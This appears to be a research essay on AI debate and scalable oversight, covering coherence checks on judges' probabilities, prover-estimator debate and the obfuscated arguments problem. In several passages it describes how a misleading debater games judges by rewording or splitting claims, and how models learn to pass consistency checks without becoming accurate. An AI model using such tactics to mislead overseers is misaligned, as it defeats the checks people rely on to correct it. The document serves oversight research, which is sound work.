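A coherent set of false beliefs is harder to exclude. The probe's formula gives a penalty of zero when a true claim is assigned 1 and its complement 0, but also when the values are reversed. Adding more logical rules doesn't solve this. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and certainty in any one combination is coherent, though only one is correct. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

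Training without correct answers therefore needs a criterion besides logical consistency to favor true answers. According to AISI, Wen and colleagues (2025) nearly matched methods that use correct labels by training a model to give answers that were free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. This can work if the model has already learned enough that true answers fit together better than false ones. It seems less likely to work when answers based on a common misconception fit together equally well, or when the model starts out with a coherent set of harmful aims. AISI asks whether the method could train away such aims, and warns that some methods of this kind could make a model misaligned, so that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

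Success may also depend on the type of task. According to AISI, Burns and colleagues (2023) found that consistency methods often gave no useful signal for reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's output.

Another difficulty is finding the questions that would expose a contradiction. A short question has obvious variants, such as its complement, but a long argument may conflict with a claim nobody thought to ask about. AISI says researchers don't know whether coherence within small sets of questions is enough to make all of a model's answers coherent. In theory it isn't, because two compound events can each fit A and B but not each other, as in the earlier example.

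Training a model to be coherent also makes coherence less useful as a test, because, as Paleka and colleagues warn, the model could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. Their experiment with GPT-4o-mini already separated coherence from accuracy without any training. They suggest having a second AI system search for checks that the first is likely to fail. This would make contradictions harder to hide but would not detect answers that are coherent and false.

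### Which results may apply to people

Grouping related questions probably makes coherence a worse guide to accuracy for both people and models. The coherence of people's general-knowledge answers was a better guide to their accuracy when researchers spaced related statements apart. A model that sees all the related events together can also make its answers agree without knowing more about the subject. Spacing is much easier with a model because each question can start a new session with no memory of the last, whereas a person may remember earlier answers and will tire after a few hundred questions.

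Complement checks may also be weak for both people and models. Karvetski and colleagues found that coherence weighting worked better on general-knowledge questions when the complement was left out, and complement checks were a poor guide to models' accuracy on the news questions. In both cases, a forecaster can pass the check without knowing the answer by giving probabilities near 50%. The stronger results for conditional probabilities need a separate test on people, who may find such questions confusing and make errors that have little to do with what they know.

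The high correlations between coherence and accuracy across models are less likely to hold for a panel of people. The models in these tests ranged from weak to strong, and their guaranteed profits in the stock experiment differed by a factor of about 100. Qualified people on a panel will usually be more alike in skill, so coherence is less useful for choosing among them. Among users of Good Judgment Open, the correlation between coherence scores and accuracy was 0.41.

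However, averaging the judgments of ten people could remove errors that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 would leave in place. The runs share the same training and therefore many of the same errors, while the people have at least partly different knowledge.

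## Checking debate judges through their subclaim probabilities

A coherence check needs several logically related claims, and AI debates supply them. In a recursive debate, one system defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. The first system then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

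In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a large change to a program and a second system that claims one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step in that function, and then to which version of a library the deployed program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

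A debate follows only one path through the argument. If every claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument ends in a million small claims, and the judge rules on one of them.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

Theoretical work on debate models the judge as an oracle, a function that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to any simple enough question, and the proofs treat those answers as true. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some of the final subclaims will still require judgment and that experts will disagree about them. They still think breaking a task down is useful as long as the subclaims are easier to judge than the whole task.

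In a 2025 sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, UK AISI makes a weaker assumption, that judges' random errors will cancel out over many training debates. This leaves systematic error as the concern. A developer could measure it in subjects such as mathematics by comparing judges' decisions with known answers, but the result may not carry over to subjects without known answers. Researchers can still measure judges' coherence in those subjects, which makes coherence a tempting substitute.

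### Prover-estimator debate

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a weakness of recursive debate that she called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, but a system called Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Bob knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but he has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten more.

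Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
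3. Bob gives a probability distribution over every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from that distribution determines whether the claim comes out true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
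6. In the last round, a human answer replaces the random draw.

Bob has now given two probabilities for the same claim, one directly and one through his distribution over its subclaims. On average, Alice's reward in step 4 is the difference between them, so she is rewarded for finding incoherence and predicting its direction. Bob can't be incoherent within a round, because he states a single distribution over all possible worlds, which takes 1,024 probabilities for ten subclaims.

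The rewards grow from round to round by a factor ρ (rho), which measures how much errors can grow from the subclaims to the claim. An argument is ρ-stable if the claim has at most a ρε probability of getting the wrong answer whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of doing so.

Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three pieces of evidence hold up, and in fact all three do. To reverse the claim, Bob must make two pieces fail together. If each piece fails with probability 0.4, the claim can fail with probability at most 0.6, so ρ is 1.5. The table shows Alice's average rewards if she is honest and the human answers a question about one piece of evidence.

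| Bob's probabilities | For agreeing at the start | For inconsistency | From the human answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim, 1 for each piece | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 for the claim, 1 for each piece | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 for the claim, 0.6 for each piece | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, but the human wrongly rejects the evidence | 0.18 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.42 |

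Bob does best by telling the truth. If he lies about the claim but not the evidence, he contradicts himself and is penalized immediately. If he understates both, his probabilities can still be coherent, and the lie can be detected only by comparing them with the human answer.

The human answer about the evidence therefore also constrains Bob's probability for the main claim, because he has to match that answer, and his probability for the main claim has to be consistent with what he says about the evidence. But without the human answer, Bob could tell a coherent set of lies without penalty, and if that answer is wrong, the honest system loses.

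The protocol also handles the number with hidden factors. Bob gives "prime" a probability of zero and gives each of the ten subclaims, that a particular range contains no factor, a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are coherent because exactly one subclaim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, 0.9 is right on average and she gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward close to what her correct answers earn. Their proof builds Bob's probabilities in small steps, projecting them after each step onto the nearest probability distribution, much as coherentization does. But every step uses the true answers, so the proof shows that such a Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. The bound on his size also contains a factor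 of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

Training may not produce such a Bob in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies. Some of these strategies exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others conveyed no information.

### Barnes's objection

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4. The researchers expect arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence to be fairly stable.

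An argument that needs every step to be right is much less stable. If it has ten true subclaims, each with a 0.1 chance of error, the errors can be arranged so that exactly one subclaim always fails. The argument then always fails too, which makes ρ equal to 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for useful training grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. If each claim follows from a majority of nine true subclaims, ρ is 1.8, and this power is about 34 for six rounds. If each claim needs all nine, it is 531,441, which is also the number of final claims in the whole argument.

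Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a protocol can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. If Alice's number is prime, her ten subclaims are all true, but Bob can still give each a probability of 0.9 and the main claim a probability of zero without contradicting himself. Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed with her comment.

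Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit. An honest estimator can win even when the argument is unstable, so they regard stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They also corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The original definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, and the corrected one limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

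Barnes saw some hope that honest debaters could find more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument, but they don't know whether a human judge can tell when evidence is independent.

### Two judges and a false claim

Prover-estimator debate checks Bob's coherence and takes the human's answer as given. We could check the human's coherence too, by asking for probabilities on related claims. Suppose the last claim in a debate is false, and two judges each assign a probability to the claim and to its negation.

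| Judge | Claim | Negation | Incoherence distance | Squared error | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The check gives a perfect score to the first judge, who is badly wrong, and fails the second, who is nearly right. Correcting the second judge's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7 improves them slightly. All of the first judge's error is hidden, in the sense used earlier, and so is most of the second's.

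Coherence weighting would make this panel less accurate. An equal-weight average of the corrected answers gives the false claim a probability of 0.60. With exponential weights and a β of 10, the second judge has a weight of about 0.24, and the panel's probability for the false claim rises to 0.78.

An example with two invented judges can't show that coherence is a bad guide on average. In most of the experiments on general knowledge and poker, coherent people were more accurate. But nobody was trying to mislead those participants. In a debate, one side may have trained on thousands of earlier debates to produce judges like the first one.

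### Why logic tests long arguments weakly

A judge's probabilities for a claim and its negation must sum to 1, so this check catches almost any careless answer. The rules are much looser for a long argument. If a judge gives each of n subclaims a probability of p, the earlier limits for a conjunction of two claims extend to all n, and the judge can coherently give their conjunction any probability from max(0, np − (n − 1)) to p.

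| Number of subclaims at 0.9 | Lowest coherent conjunction | If independent | Highest coherent conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

A judge who gives ten subclaims 0.9 each can therefore give their conjunction any probability from 0 to 0.9 without violating the rules of probability. The correct value is 0.9 if the subclaims are either all true or all false, and 0 if exactly one is false and nobody knows which, as with the hidden factor.

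Many arguments constrain the judge even less. Ten subclaims may be enough to prove a conclusion that could also be true for some other reason. The conclusion must then be at least as probable as the conjunction, but it has no upper limit below 1. If each subclaim has a probability of 0.9, the judge can coherently give the conclusion any probability from 0 to 1.

Conditional probabilities narrow the range. The judge gives the probability of the first subclaim, then of each later one assuming all the earlier ones are true. The product of these numbers is the probability that all ten are true. If every answer is 0.9, the conjunction must be about 0.35, and a judge who gives it 0.8 has contradicted themselves. If the first answer is 0.9 and the other nine are 0.99, the conjunction is about 0.82. The questions make the judge say how much the subclaims depend on one another, which can't be worked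 out from the ten separate probabilities. Among language models, checks involving conditional probabilities were also the best guide to accuracy.

The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them, and small mistakes multiply. A judge who says 0.95 instead of 0.9 ten times implies a conjunction of 0.60 instead of 0.35, so a large contradiction may come from slight overconfidence rather than confusion about the argument.

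An analyst could avoid the first problem by asking for the probability that the first two subclaims are both true, then the first three, and so on. If each subclaim has a probability of 0.9, each new answer must be no higher than the one before and no more than 0.1 below it. These rules are linear, so the guarantee still holds. The check adds eight questions to those about the ten subclaims and their conjunction, and an analyst would have to space them out.

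### Errors that leave a judge coherent

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025), Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He suggests letting Bob overwrite the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives such errors.

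It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should cover. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face. Trained debaters might steer half of their debates to questions in that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong half the time.

A reader asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Coherence can also help a little by setting a minimum for the error rate, though a safety argument needs a maximum. If judges give a yes-or-no answer to a claim and another to its negation, exactly one of the two answers is wrong whenever they contradict each other. Contradictions in 6% of pairs therefore mean that at least 3% of the answers are wrong.

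Checking for contradictions won't reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability, saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, and revised their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

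After the research, participants became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research advice written by the model, which did not help. That group got 73% of the questions right, and the other group got 74%. The model got 75%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

Many participants said they became more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the model. A coherence check would reassure an analyst similarly. Suppose a participant moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on the wrong answer and from 0.3 to 0.2 on the right one. Both pairs of probabilities are coherent, but the total squared error rises from 0.98 to 1.28. Recchia and colleagues didn't test multi-turn debates, and they caution that a stronger protocol might reduce the bias.

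Judges can also stay coherent while counting the same evidence more than once. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows that an ideal judge would combine independent evidence by adding the log-odds that each piece contributes. If a claim starts at even odds and three independent pieces each favor it by 3 to 1, the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If all three repeat a single source, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 0.75. A judge who misses the repetition and answers 0.96 for the claim and 0.04 for its negation is still coherent, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

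Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to using debate on AI safety research. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but rest on one shared assumption. Each paper has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers are wrong only when the shared assumption is wrong, the chance is 0.2. Both probabilities are coherent, as is any value between them.

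Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no good way to recombine correlated probabilities. Bob's distribution in prover-estimator debate can at least represent a correlation. But the human answers a question about only one subclaim, which can't directly show whether Bob has the correlation right.

### When a debater writes the questions

Researchers chose the related claims in the earlier experiments, but in prover-estimator debate Alice chooses them and can use a judge's incoherence against Bob. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. He imagined judges who find favorably worded claims probable and unfavorably worded ones improbable.

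Suppose a judge assigns a claim a probability of 0.9 when it is worded favorably and 0.3 when it is worded unfavorably. If Bob has given the claim 0.9, Alice says this is too high and restates the claim unfavorably for the last round. If he has given it 0.3, she says this is too low and restates it favorably. Either way, she gains 0.6 on average. If Bob changes his estimate to suit the new wording, he contradicts his earlier estimate and is penalized for that instead. In effect, Alice has a Dutch book against the judge, but Bob takes the losses.

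Coherentization could fix this particular problem. If an analyst collects the judge's answers to both wordings and scores Bob against the corrected value of 0.6, Bob can answer 0.6 and Alice gains nothing by rewording. The corrected value may still be far from the truth, and the fix works only if someone notices that the two wordings mean the same thing.

Alice can also influence the correction by choosing how to divide a claim. Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and Alice splits it into three vivid, mutually exclusive possibilities that each get 0.2. The parts sum to 0.6, twice the whole. Least squares lowers each part to 0.125 and raises the whole to 0.375. This removes the contradiction but gives Alice part of what she wanted, because the correction weights the judge's answers to her questions as heavily as the original answer.

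UK AISI's safety case sketch warns that a debater could also define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks right but together they don't support the conclusion. A judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the change. An analyst who misses it would enforce a logical relation that doesn't exist, and the correction could make the judge's answers worse.

These problems suggest that someone other than the debaters should write the claims used for the check. Training could still defeat the check, though. Bowkis and colleagues point out that optimizing for human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes where people are least likely to catch them. If developers gave coherent judges more weight, debaters would learn to win by leading judges to coherent but wrong probabilities, just as a model trained for consistency can learn to pass consistency checks without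 becoming more accurate.

### Coherence as a screen for careless judges

Coherence is more useful for detecting judges who are careless, confused or answering at random. Suppose an analyst asks each judge for the probabilities of three claims and their negations, with each claim well separated from its negation, and accepts a judge only if the two probabilities in each pair sum to between 0.8 and 1.2. Someone who picks numbers at random from 0 to 1 passes one pair 36% of the time and all three about 5% of the time. A careful judge whose answers have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 passes all three about 99% of the time.

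The screen requires six short answers and no answer key. It would also catch a judge who misread a negation and gave both sides 0.9. To catch a judge who always answers 0.5, the analyst should add three mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case. If many judges contradict themselves on the same pair, the wording is probably the problem, and the analyst can rewrite the question before the debate judges' answers affect any training.

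Screening out bad judges may matter a lot. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on advice from a single AI system only when the judge, a weaker model, was above some threshold of ability. A coherence screen might remove judges below such a threshold, but only if coherence reflects the kind of ability that debate requires.

Judges' own confidence is another signal that needs no answer key. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether weighting judges by confidence would improve training. The first evidence from debates is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, and judgments made with high confidence after the debate were more reliable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), accuracy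 hardly varied with confidence, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

This kind of screen is only for deciding whether to use a judge's answers, ask the judge again or send the debate to someone else. Unlike coherence weighting, it doesn't require coherent judges to be the most accurate.

### An experiment that could decide the question

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that adjusts debate judges' subclaim probabilities to make them coherent. Debate studies measure other things. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), for example, measured accuracy, changes in belief and confidence among people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the distance from models' probabilities to the nearest coherent set, but it studies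 the stability of models' beliefs rather than debate judging. It finds that the probabilities are almost never exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments.

A decisive experiment would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for a specialist but hard for other people, or questions drawn from research finished after the AI systems' training data ends. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Jacob Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof.

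Each debate would have one honest debater and one misleading one, and the researchers would randomly choose which of them divides the claim into subclaims. This random choice is the most important part of the design because it would show whether coherent judges are more accurate only when the honest debater chooses the subclaims. If so, an overseer could not rely on coherence when the misleading debater chooses them, which is when the overseer needs it.

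Judges would rate the main claim, its negation, the subclaims and some conjunctions of increasing length. Someone who knows neither the answer nor which debater is honest would write the additional claims. For half of the debates, each judge would see the related claims in a row. For the other half, the researchers would spread them among questions about other debates, because spacing made coherence a better sign of knowledge in the general-knowledge experiments.

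To separate the effects of correction, averaging and weighting, the researchers would compare five probabilities for each main claim:

- one judge's stated probability
- the same judge's corrected probability
- the equal-weight average of the stated probabilities
- the equal-weight average of the corrected probabilities
- the coherence-weighted average of the corrected probabilities

Researchers should score the main claim by itself, because the theorem already guarantees a lower total squared error across all the related claims. They should also fix the weighting function and β in advance, and compare the coherence-weighted average with an equal-weight average pushed towards 0 or 1.

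As a benchmark, the researchers would apply the same correction and averaging to random numbers and to a judge who always answers 0.5, because random numbers improved by about the same percentage as the intelligence analysts' judgments did.

The experiment would need about 85 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between judges' coherence and accuracy, and about 194 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Comparing the correlations under honest and misleading debaters would require more judges.

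Barnes favors experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and would want them to reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard, a test of a coherence check should report how often judges who pass the check are still wrong, especially when a misleading debater has chosen the subclaims.
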